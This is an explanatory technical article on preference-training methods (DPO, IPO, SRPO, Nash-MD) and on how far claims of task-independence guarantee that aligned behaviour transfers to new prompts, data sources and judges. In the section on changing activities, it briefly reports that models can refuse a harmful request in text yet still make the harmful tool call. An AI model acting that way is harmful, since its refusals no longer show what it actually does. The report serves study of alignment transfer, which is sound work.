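# What task-independent training objectives can guarantee about whether aligned behavior carries over to new tasks

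## Preference training and the ways a task can change

Preference training changes which answers a language model is likely to give, after the model has learned from its main body of text. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen one become more likely. This is a standard way to make a model helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests, which is roughly what people mean when they call a model aligned.

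Preference training uses comparisons from a particular collection of requests, answers and judges. Users then make requests for which nobody compared answers, and the good behavior may or may not carry over to them. For some training methods, there is a mathematical claim that the solution does not depend on the training task and so should survive a change of task. How useful this claim is depends on what "task" means. Here a task is a distribution of requests together with the standard by which judges rate the answers, and it can change in several quite different ways.

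### One prompt, two completions

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing, giving a reason and naming a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A judge picks the polite answer.

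The request is the prompt, x, and each answer is a completion, y. The model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible completion of every prompt. Training moves probability from some completions to others.

Another judge might have preferred the blunt reply, so *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability p(y ≻ y'|x) as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers reply y to reply y' for the prompt x. If 88 people in 100 would pick the polite reply, that probability is 0.88. A dataset usually holds only one person's verdict on each pair of replies, so training has to estimate the probability from those verdicts.

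Most methods add an assumption about where these probabilities come from. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives each completion a single score r(x,y), usually called its reward, and sets

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, regardless of how high or low the scores themselves are. Equal scores give one half, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88, so the polite reply scores about 2 points above the blunt one.

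The Bradley–Terry assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose nine judges in ten prefer A to B, and nine in ten prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply to 81 to 1, so almost 99 percent must prefer A to C. If only nine in ten do, no set of scores can match all three preference rates, even though the majority ranks the three consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero for every three completions A, B and C.

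Pooling preferences from different judges can break the condition badly. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three judges each rank three completions consistently, but two of the three judges prefer the first completion to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

### From verdicts to a trained model

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, which predicts scores, to the verdicts. Then the policy trains to produce completions with high scores, under a penalty:

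maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and that without the penalty the policy can drift away from that text or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

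This KL-regularized problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities sum to one. For the two emails, the score difference of 2 multiplies the odds of the polite reply by e², about 7.4, when β is 1. Halve β and the factor is about 55.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

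Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and Z(x) cancels, because both completions answer the same prompt. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy and the reference alone. The separate reward model is no longer needed, and the developer can train the policy directly to make the recorded verdicts likely. That is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss, with y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, is

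L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

The loss falls when the policy makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference policy. The loser can still remain the more likely answer. If the reference policy made the blunt email twenty times as likely as the polite one, raising the polite email's relative probability by a factor of 7.4 leaves the blunt email almost three times as likely. More generally, Wills and colleagues point out that success by DPO's own measure does not show that the model now writes better answers.

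### What the data can pin down

In practice, the E in the loss is an average over a finite set of comparisons. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the training data pooled together, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes standard DPO in these terms. The population optimum is the policy that would minimize the loss given unlimited data from the same source and perfect optimization. Theorems about training objectives are very often about this ideal policy.

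Even unlimited data can leave a policy unconstrained outside the data's support, which is the set of prompts or completions to which the data distribution gives positive probability. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three completions. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the data record only that the first beats the second. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for those two, so a policy can minimize it by driving the second completion's probability to zero and moving much of the freed probability to the third, which no judge ever saw. The two-stage recipe gives the third completion zero probability, because its solution multiplies by the reference probability, which is zero.

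The last term, well-specified, describes a model class that contains the exact solution, so that some setting of the parameters gets everything right. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study DPO's population optimum when preferences do follow Bradley–Terry. If the policy class can express the true scores, DPO finds the right policy regardless of how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the comparisons suffice to determine the scores. If the class cannot express them, the optimum depends on those frequencies. They consider this second case the usual one, because a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and completion.

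### Four changes that go by one name

Jian and Yang split preference data into three parts: the distribution of prompts, the distribution of completion pairs for a given prompt, and the distribution of verdicts for a given prompt and pair. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

The first thing that can change is the source of the completions. The judges compared samples from a distribution μ(y|x), perhaps an older, clumsier model whose emails to the professor ranged from blunt to insulting. A better source would have produced different comparisons, even with the same prompts and judges. Choi and colleagues mean μ by "training task" when they call the solution of their method, SRPO, independent of the training task. Some mismatch exists from the start because, as *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out, the completions come from μ and the desired policy is a different distribution.

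Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which the choice of completions to compare causes DPO to lower a policy's average score. Three completions, called best, middling and poor, have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy starts out uniform and has one adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of the middling completion while lowering that of the best, or the reverse. If nearly all comparisons are between middling and poor, DPO shifts probability from the best completion to the middling one, and the trained policy earns a lower average score than the untrained one. If most comparisons had been between middling and best, the parameter would have moved the other way. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, and the failure occurs even with unlimited clean data.

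Most people picture a change of prompts when they hear "new task". Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 36 percent of the time on news articles. For PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, the figures were 57 and 26 percent.

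The drop may not measure how much alignment failed to transfer, because the human summaries differ between the two datasets and news may just be harder for the model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested the same kind of shift with newer models and also measured them before any tuning. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B already fell from 45 percent on Reddit to 16 percent on news, while untuned OLMo-3-7B fell only from 42 to 39. On their milder test, from engineering questions to cooking questions, the untuned Llama did better on the new prompts than on the old ones. A raw gap between two sets of prompts is therefore weak evidence about training without a baseline. Their third test checks whether a model trained for safety on requests about cybercrime is also safe on requests about violence and physical harm.

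The standard of judgment can also change while prompts and completions stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues found an example while checking whether GPT-4 was a fair judge of summaries. When they asked GPT-4 which summary better captured the important points, DPO summaries beat PPO summaries in 47 percent of comparisons. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54 percent. Human judges preferred DPO in 58 percent. Replacing the judges can also change which completion wins. In the example of the three judges above, the pooled probability that the first completion beats the second is two thirds, but one judge always prefers the second, so the probability falls to zero if only that judge remains.

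Finally, the activity itself can change, as when a model trained on chat starts to use tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) and *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) both report that a model can refuse in text and still make the harmful tool call. This kind of change does not fit neatly into the three-part split, because the completions are now actions whose results feed back into the next prompt.

In practice, tasks usually change in several ways at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotator instructions. When accuracy drops from one dataset to another, as it did from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, the drop alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

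### Three kinds of guarantee

The most common kind of guarantee concerns the population optimum. For example, if preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the policy class is rich enough, minimizing the DPO loss yields the right policy. Wills and colleagues separate several reasons a real training run misses that policy: the network may be too small, there may be too little data, or the preferences may not fit any set of scores. A bigger network helps with the first problem and more data with the second, but neither helps with the third.

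They also use a standard bound to limit how much accuracy is lost when the loss is slightly above its minimum. Accuracy here is how often the policy, compared with the reference, raises the probability of the completion that judges prefer relative to the other one. If the loss is within ε of the lowest value any predictor could reach, accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible, so an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. These results all hold on average over the distribution that supplied the training data. Extending them to a new distribution of prompts requires a further argument that connects the two distributions.

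A worst-case guarantee covers a stated set of distributions. In distributionally robust optimization, the developer specifies which changes to allow, and training minimizes the loss under the worst of them. Jian and Yang's method allows the prompts to move by up to a stated distance, the preference probabilities to change by up to a stated amount, and the shares of different groups in the data to shift. If the preference probabilities may change by 0.1, the 0.88 for the polite email could become anything from 0.78 to 0.98. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss for any distribution in the set, but the bound no longer applies if a new panel of judges puts the number at 0.3. The guarantee assumes that the distribution the model eventually encounters is in the set, and the training data cannot confirm this.

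The most ambitious kind of guarantee covers good behavior in any unseen environment, where an environment is one of several data sources whose distributions differ. These environments cannot all be listed, so the guarantee must rely on an assumption about what they share, including those nobody has sampled. Tests cannot replace that assumption. Le and colleagues propose a method that keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, and it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. One of their models, trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a weaker model, was 4.7 points more accurate than that weaker model on one unseen dataset and 2.6 points less accurate on another. They state that the method does not guarantee positive transfer for every pair of datasets.

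Any training objective's guarantee covers only certain changes and depends on certain assumptions, so two methods can both be called "robust" while covering different changes. Jian and Yang allow for changes in prompts and verdicts but hold the distribution of completion pairs fixed, reasoning that an existing dataset determines it. Independence from the sampling distribution concerns the distribution of completion pairs, which they hold fixed.

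## How SRPO makes its solution independent of the sampling distribution

Choi and colleagues designed Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) so that its solution would not depend on μ(y|x), "the distribution used to generate preference data". Their phrase "independent of the training task" refers only to independence from this distribution. Their theorem does not cover changes in prompts or judges.

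### How μ gets into a solution

The dependence is easiest to see in identity preference optimization (IPO). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO to fix a weakness of DPO. If every judge prefers one completion to another, the Bradley–Terry model fits only when the difference in scores is infinite, so DPO drives the rejected completion's probability to zero no matter how large β is. Unanimous verdicts are common in practice, even where a larger panel would disagree, because most pairs get only one or a few judgments.

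IPO drops the scores and works with preference probabilities directly. It rates each completion by its average chance of beating a rival drawn from the sampling distribution:

p(y ≻ μ|x) = the average of p(y ≻ y'|x) over y' drawn from μ(·|x).

Training maximizes this average under the usual KL penalty, and the solution has the same form as the one for RLHF, with the average in place of the reward:

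π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(p(y ≻ μ|x)/β) / Z(x).

Because the average can never exceed 1, the penalty always limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose there are two completions, the reference policy and the sampling distribution are both uniform, and all judges prefer the same completion. IPO gives the preferred completion a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 when β is 1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 for every β.

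The drawback is that μ now appears in the solution. An email of middling quality gets a high rating if the emails it was compared with were mostly insulting and a low one if they were mostly excellent, even though the judges' preferences are the same in both cases.

### A generator and a reviser

SRPO trains two policies. The generator π(y|x) writes a draft y for the prompt. The reviser π†(y'|y,x) receives the prompt together with the draft and writes a new version y'. For each prompt, the objective is

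min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y' ≻ y|x) − β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where y comes from the generator and y' from the reviser.

The maximization finds the reviser whose revisions most often beat the draft. The minimization finds the generator whose drafts that reviser can improve least. The objective penalizes both policies for moving away from the reference model, and the two penalties have opposite signs only because one policy maximizes and the other minimizes. Both completions come from the policies themselves, so μ appears in neither the objective nor its solution.

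Min-max problems are often hard to train, because each side's target moves while the other side learns. Here both sides have exact solutions. For a given draft, the reviser faces the KL-regularized problem of the previous section with p(y' ≻ y|x) as the reward, so the best reviser is

π†*(y'|y,x) = π_ref(y'|y,x) · exp(p(y' ≻ y|x)/β) / Z*(y,x),

Z*(y,x) = the sum over y' of π_ref(y'|y,x) · exp(p(y' ≻ y|x)/β).

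In RLHF the corresponding Z only makes the probabilities sum to one, but in SRPO Z*(y,x) also measures how much room for improvement a draft y has. It is large when the reference model, asked to revise y, would often produce something that judges prefer.

Substituting the best reviser into the objective leaves the generator to minimize the average of β log Z*(y,x) plus its own KL penalty. The solution is

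π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) / Z*(y,x).

SRPO's generator weights each draft by its probability under the reference model, divided by the draft's room for improvement. The formula for these weights contains the reference model, the judges' preferences and β, but not the sampling distribution μ.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to return either of the two emails to the professor when asked to revise, and let β be 1. The polite email has Z* = (e^0.5 + e^0.12)/2 ≈ 1.39, where 0.5 is its chance of beating itself and 0.12 is the blunt email's chance of beating it. The blunt email has Z* = (e^0.5 + e^0.88)/2 ≈ 2.03. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the odds of the polite email by 1.46, compared with 7.4 for DPO with the same β. IPO also gives 1.46 for any μ that includes both emails. The sampling distribution affects IPO's result only when there are more than two completions.

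Nash-MD, an earlier method, treats preference training as a game between policies, and the equilibrium of that game does not depend on μ either. Choi and colleagues note that their problem would become the one Nash-MD solves if the reviser could not see the draft. But Nash-MD has to generate new completions throughout training and evaluate them with a learned model, which may itself depend on μ, while SRPO uses a fixed dataset.

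### From the game to an ordinary loss

Nobody can compute Z* for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. Choi and colleagues get rid of it in the way DPO gets rid of Z(x), by solving for the preference probability and subtracting. Two abbreviations keep the formulas short:

R(y'|y) = log(π†(y'|y,x) / π_ref(y'|y,x)) and G(y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

R measures how far training has moved the reviser on a given revision, and G measures how far it has moved the generator on a given draft.

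The best reviser satisfies p(y' ≻ y|x) = β R(y'|y) + β log Z*(y,x). A completion beats itself half the time, so the same equation with y in place of y' reads 1/2 = β R(y|y) + β log Z*(y,x). Subtracting the two removes Z*:

p(y' ≻ y|x) = 1/2 + β [R(y'|y) − R(y|y)].

The reviser's loss is the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

To bring in the generator, they use its own solution, by which log Z*(y,x) equals −G(y) up to a constant that is the same for all completions. They write the reviser's equation once with y as the draft and y' as the revision, and once with the roles exchanged. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

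p(y' ≻ y|x) = 1/2 + (β/2) [R(y'|y) + G(y') − R(y|y') − G(y)].

(The published equation has G(y) and G(y') the wrong way round, but the loss for actual data has them in the order given here.) The squared error of this equation is the joint loss, because it trains both policies. The full SRPO loss mixes the two:

L = (1 − α) · joint loss + α · reviser's loss.

Preference data record only which response won, so the developer replaces p(y' ≻ y|x) with 1 if y' won and 0 if it lost. These labels average to p(y' ≻ y|x), and squared error is smallest at the average, so with unlimited data the replacement doesn't change the solution. One network can serve as the generator when given only the prompt and as the reviser when the prompt also contains a draft. SRPO then becomes supervised training on ordinary preference pairs, with no reward model and no Bradley–Terry assumption.

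The pairs still come from μ, which determines how much weight each pair gets in the average. If the two policies can satisfy the equation for every pair at once, the weights don't affect the optimum, as long as μ gives some weight to every pair that matters.

IPO generally cannot match every preference exactly. Three completions have three pairwise preference probabilities, but a policy over them has only two free parameters, so IPO has to compromise, and μ determines how. SRPO's reviser adds two free parameters for each of the three possible drafts, for a total of eight, which is enough to match every preference exactly. SRPO's solution is therefore independent of μ because the added flexibility makes the model class well-specified. Gopalan and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, whose optimum depends on the pair frequencies only when the policy class cannot express the true scores.

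The flexibility also explains why the loss needs both parts. With α = 1, the generator drops out of the formula. With α = 0, there are three equations for eight free numbers, so the generator could stay exactly where it started while the reviser fit all the preferences. Choi and colleagues state their theorem for every α from 0 to 1, but for two separate policies, only values strictly between them determine the generator.

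### Three completions by hand

Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and three completions. Each entry in the table is the chance that the row's completion beats the column's.

| | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| y1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Most judges prefer y2 in a comparison with either y0 or y1, so y2 is the natural winner. But y0 beats y1 almost every time, while y2 beats y1 only three times in four, so any method that gives heavy weight to wins against y1 will favor y0.

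The reference policy is uniform and β is 1. Under a uniform μ, the average chance of winning is (0.50 + 0.99 + 0.30)/3 ≈ 0.60 for y0, 0.25 for y1 and 0.65 for y2. If μ instead produces y1 in 70 percent of draws and y0 and y2 in 15 percent each, the average for y0 rises to 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.81, while the averages for y1 and y2 become 0.39 and 0.71. The response that IPO makes most likely therefore changes from y2 to y0.

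For SRPO the calculation uses the columns of the table, since Z* depends on how often each possible revision beats the draft:

- Z*(y0) = (e^0.50 + e^0.01 + e^0.70)/3 ≈ 1.56
- Z*(y1) = (e^0.99 + e^0.50 + e^0.75)/3 ≈ 2.15
- Z*(y2) = (e^0.30 + e^0.25 + e^0.50)/3 ≈ 1.43

The reciprocals are 0.64, 0.46 and 0.70, and dividing each by their sum gives the policy. The next table compares the population optima, with probabilities in the order y0, y1, y2. The DPO row comes from numerically minimizing the DPO loss for the same preferences.

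| Method | Uniform μ | μ skewed toward y1 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.36, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.26, 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.40, 0.07, 0.53 | 0.63, 0.06, 0.31 |
| SRPO | 0.36, 0.26, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.26, 0.39 |

DPO moves the most here. It would not have moved at all had the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, which these do not.

IPO's change looks small only because β = 1 keeps every policy near the uniform reference. With β = 0.1, IPO gives y2 a probability of 62 percent under the uniform μ, but under the skewed μ it favors y0, with a probability of 74 percent. SRPO gives y2 a probability of 87 percent in both cases.

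Choi and colleagues also ran all three methods on 10,000 pairs sampled from each μ. The most probable response changed from y2 to y0 between the two datasets under DPO and IPO, but remained y2 under SRPO. SRPO's probabilities still differed slightly between the datasets, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the limited number of samples.

The example also has a uniform reference reviser, and SRPO's solution depends on that choice. Suppose the reference model revises any draft to y1 70 percent of the time and to each of the other completions 15 percent of the time. SRPO's solution is then about 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36, so y0 again has the highest probability. IPO compares a completion with alternatives drawn from μ, while SRPO compares it with revisions the reference model would propose, so a skew in those revisions can do the same damage as a skew in the data, at least when β is large. When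 β is small, the strongest alternative dominates Z* and the skew matters less.

### Why the property might help on new tasks

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect better results on new tasks. One, which follows directly from the formulas, is that the average chance of beating the completions in the dataset is a poor measure of quality when the behavior a developer wants on a new task is very different from those completions. This seems right for rival completions to a given prompt. A model that learned mainly from comparisons with insulting emails has learned what beats an insulting email, which may not help it choose between two good ones. But the argument does not explain how the model should treat a prompt for which there are no comparisons.

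The SRPO paper's other main reason is that a network may learn to improve an answer more easily than to produce the best one directly. The best possible answer is probably not in the dataset, particularly when language models wrote the completions, but a pair of completions does show how a worse answer differs from a better one. The paper suggests that a model trained on such pairs picks up "rules" for improving text. Such rules could plausibly carry over to new prompts, since "cut the repetition" is good advice for a summary of almost anything. This is a hypothesis about how networks generalize, though, and it would be just as plausible if the SRPO solution did depend on μ.

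They also expect SRPO to do well on benchmarks that cover many tasks, where existing methods tend to specialize in the tasks that appear most often in the data, but they left testing this for future work. The theorem gives only limited support for this expectation, because how often a kind of task appears depends mostly on the distribution of prompts.

### Summaries of news from a model trained on Reddit

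In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, first on 116,000 human-written examples from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and then on 93,000 human comparisons of summaries from the same dataset. SRPO, DPO and IPO all started from the same model. They tested on new material using XSum, a dataset of news articles. For the first 1,024 test items in each dataset, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the human-written one.

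Each model wrote a summary and then revised it several times, with its previous attempt included in the prompt as an example summary. SRPO had trained for this and the other two methods had not. On XSum, Choi and colleagues report the following lead over DPO, in percentage points of win rate against the human summaries:

| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO's lead over DPO | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

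After five revisions, SRPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 90 percent of the time. Revising did not improve DPO's or IPO's summaries. The gap between the methods was smaller on Reddit posts, which Choi and colleagues say they expected because robustness matters less when the test data resembles the training data.

The headline figure of 15 points was measured after five revisions, which means writing six summaries instead of one and using much more computation at test time. DPO got the same number of attempts, but a DPO model isn't trained to revise and could have used them differently, for example by writing six independent summaries and keeping the best. The fairer comparison is before any revision, where the lead is still a large 10.5 points.

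Going from Reddit to XSum still doesn't test the theorem, because it changes the prompts, and the theorem concerns the completions sampled for given prompts. All three methods learned from the same comparisons, so μ was the same throughout. A direct test would collect completions from two quite different models for the same prompts, have the same panel of judges compare them, train SRPO on each set of comparisons, and check whether it reaches the same solution both times. Choi and colleagues did this only in the three-completion example.

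Other differences between the methods could explain some of SRPO's lead. The DPO settings came from Rafailov and colleagues, and the penalty weight β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for SRPO. In the sample outputs, the DPO and IPO summaries for an XSum article about the removal of personal items from graves in Wales both describe an unrelated court case about speeding points. Two models are unlikely to invent the same court case, so the summaries probably belong to another article. If the mix-up is only in the printed table, it doesn't affect the win rates, but if it also occurred during scoring, it would have lowered them for DPO and IPO.

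Varying α gives some evidence about where SRPO's gains come from. Training on the reviser's loss alone (α = 1) nearly matches the best result, while training on the joint loss alone (α = 0) falls short of it. Mixing the two seems to help somewhat, mainly on XSum. At α = 1 the loss has no term for the generator, which changes only because it shares a network with the reviser, so the formula for π* cannot explain most of the improvement. Independence from μ may still help, since the reviser's own solution doesn't depend on μ either, but the idea about learning rules for improvement fits the result at least as well.

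### General requests and a commercial model

In a second, broader experiment, Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers to many kinds of requests. The competing methods were also better tuned this time, because the researchers searched for good settings for every method. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model. SRPO beat DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one revision. With one revision, it won 56 percent of comparisons with Meta's model. More than one revision made the answers worse.

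They also compared SRPO's answers directly with those of each competitor. RPO and SimPO are variants of DPO.

| SRPO's win rate against | DPO | IPO | RPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 53.7% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 63.1% |
| One revision by each model | 67.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 4 points in either direction, so on first drafts SRPO is clearly ahead only of SimPO. It is about level with IPO, even though IPO's solution depends on μ and SRPO's does not. The large margins appear after revision, where SRPO has the advantage of having been trained to revise.

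Cohere, where Choi and colleagues developed SRPO, has since used it in a commercial model. According to the model's technical report, *Command A* (2025), the company tried SRPO, DPO, IPO and an older method, SLiC, for teaching the model to follow instructions. SRPO did best across the evaluation tasks, and Cohere used it for the final model and again in a last round of training. The report also makes a stronger version of the theoretical claim, that independence from the sampling distribution "ensures greater generalisation and stability in varied deployment scenarios". It gives no scores for the separate methods, so readers can't tell how large SRPO's advantage was or whether it was greater on unfamiliar tasks. Cohere chose IPO for safety training.

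## What independence from the sampling distribution leaves open

Choi and colleagues conclude that SRPO is "completely robust to changes in μ", the sampling distribution. Many standard methods have the same property under suitable conditions, but language models only partly meet those conditions, and a new prompt falls outside them entirely.

### A property of ordinary regression

Preference training is a kind of regression. The input is a prompt with two completions, the output is a judge's verdict, and μ determines which inputs appear in the data. Replacing μ while keeping the same judges changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between input and output, which statisticians call covariate shift.

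Suppose the true relation is y = x². A straight line fitted to unlimited data with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 has slope 1, and one fitted between 1 and 2 has slope 3. A fitted parabola is y = x² in both cases. The line depends on where the inputs lie because no line matches the curve everywhere, so the fit favors the region with the most data.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument in a few lines and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Let θ* be the true parameters, P any distribution of inputs, and R the average negative log-likelihood. Then

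R(θ) − R(θ*) = the average over x from P of KL( p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) ≥ 0.

A KL divergence is never negative, so θ* minimizes the loss for every P. If P also has full support, any other minimizer must make the same predictions as θ*.

DPO's solution doesn't depend on the sampling distribution μ when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) + constant predicts every preference probability exactly, so it minimizes every term of the loss, whatever weights μ gives them.

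*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also proves the converse, that if DPO's solution is the same for every μ with full support, the preferences must follow Bradley–Terry. The proof lets μ concentrate on two completions, which forces the solution to match the preference between them. A solution that is the same for every μ must therefore match the preference between every pair, so its scores reproduce all the preferences.

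SRPO adds independence from the sampling distribution for preferences that no set of scores can represent. This is useful because pooled judgments often break the Bradley–Terry condition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with users whose preferences differ, in which raising one completion's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent reversed DPO's ranking of the other two. The reversal occurs even with full coverage and unlimited data.

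### Nash learning gets there by another route

Nash-MD is also independent of the sampling distribution, even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Munos, Valko and colleagues designed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers their policy's completion. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching policies, and it depends only on the preferences.

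With the usual KL penalties on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason, which is that the penalties make the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. Each player faces a KL-regularized problem of the familiar kind, so the equilibrium satisfies

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( p(y ≻ π*|x)/β ) / Z(x).

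This is IPO's solution with π* in place of μ. A completion now has to do well against the trained policy's own completions, and the solution no longer depends on μ. In the three-completion example with β = 1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.36, 0.26 and 0.39, the same as SRPO's solution to two decimals.

The solution still depends on the reference policy, π_ref. Munos and colleagues mention that π_ref may well be the policy that generated the preference data, in which case changing the data source changes π_ref and therefore the solution. SRPO's independence from μ likewise assumes that the developer changes the data but keeps the reference policy fixed.

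Munos and colleagues argue that the learned preference model in Nash-MD depends less on the data source than a reward model does. They prove that when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward scores change with the sampling distribution. The ideal preference model does not depend on that distribution, because it returns the true preference probability for each pair. They limit this claim to prompts and completions in the distribution's support, and say that the dependence may return with an approximate model or finite data.

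Experiments by Munos and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of opponent matters, though not on new tasks. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. In 84 percent of comparisons, the judge preferred a model trained against a mixture of its current and starting policies to one trained only against the starting policy. The judge also preferred the mixture-trained model to an RLHF model 60 percent of the time, but Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair because the two methods rely on different learned models.

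### A formula that describes DPO only under Bradley–Terry

Choi and colleagues argue that DPO depends on μ from a formula they give for both DPO and IPO:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (1/β) · average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y'|x)) over y' from μ ).

Ψ leaves the probability unchanged for IPO and converts it to log odds for DPO. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, find that DPO has no general closed form. Its solution satisfies only the condition that each completion's true average chance of beating a draw from μ equals the average chance that the fitted scores predict.

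The formula solves a different problem, which is to maximize the average log odds of winning under a KL penalty. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this problem has the same solution as DPO if Bradley–Terry holds. In that case, the log odds are r(x,y) − r(x,y'), and averaging over y' subtracts the same number from every completion's score, so μ cancels. The formula is therefore correct for DPO exactly when DPO doesn't depend on μ.

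Outside that case, the formula can rank the wrong completion first. For the three completions with uniform μ and β = 1, it gives 0.63, 0.03 and 0.34, which puts y0 first, whereas the DPO loss favors y2. The conclusion that DPO depends on μ is still right for these preferences, but the formula doesn't establish it.

### Independent of μ and still a poor ranking

A solution can be the same for every μ without being a good one. Chen and colleagues test IPO against three requirements borrowed from the theory of voting:

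- If one completion beats every other in a majority of judgments, it should get the highest probability. Voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner.
- The smallest group whose members all beat everything outside the group should rank above the rest.
- If majority preferences put the completions in a consistent order, the probabilities should follow that order.

They prove that no fixed μ makes IPO meet any of these for all preferences. For each μ, they construct preferences under which the Condorcet winner comes second.

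A μ chosen to suit the preferences can make IPO rank the Condorcet winner first. If nearly all samples are the winner, every other completion is judged mainly by its chance of beating the winner, which is below one half, while the winner scores about one half against itself. To choose μ this way, the developer has to know roughly which completion wins before collecting the data, although a model that usually produces good answers would push μ in that direction anyway. But for some preferences with a consistent majority order, no μ with full support lets IPO reproduce the full order.

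SRPO also has the first problem. Consider a variant of the three-completion example in which y2 beats each of the others in 55 percent of judgments, making it a narrow Condorcet winner, while y0 still beats y1 in 99 percent. With β = 1 and uniform references, SRPO gives y0 a probability of 0.38, y1 0.27 and y2 0.35. For every μ, y0 ranks first because it beats y1 so often.

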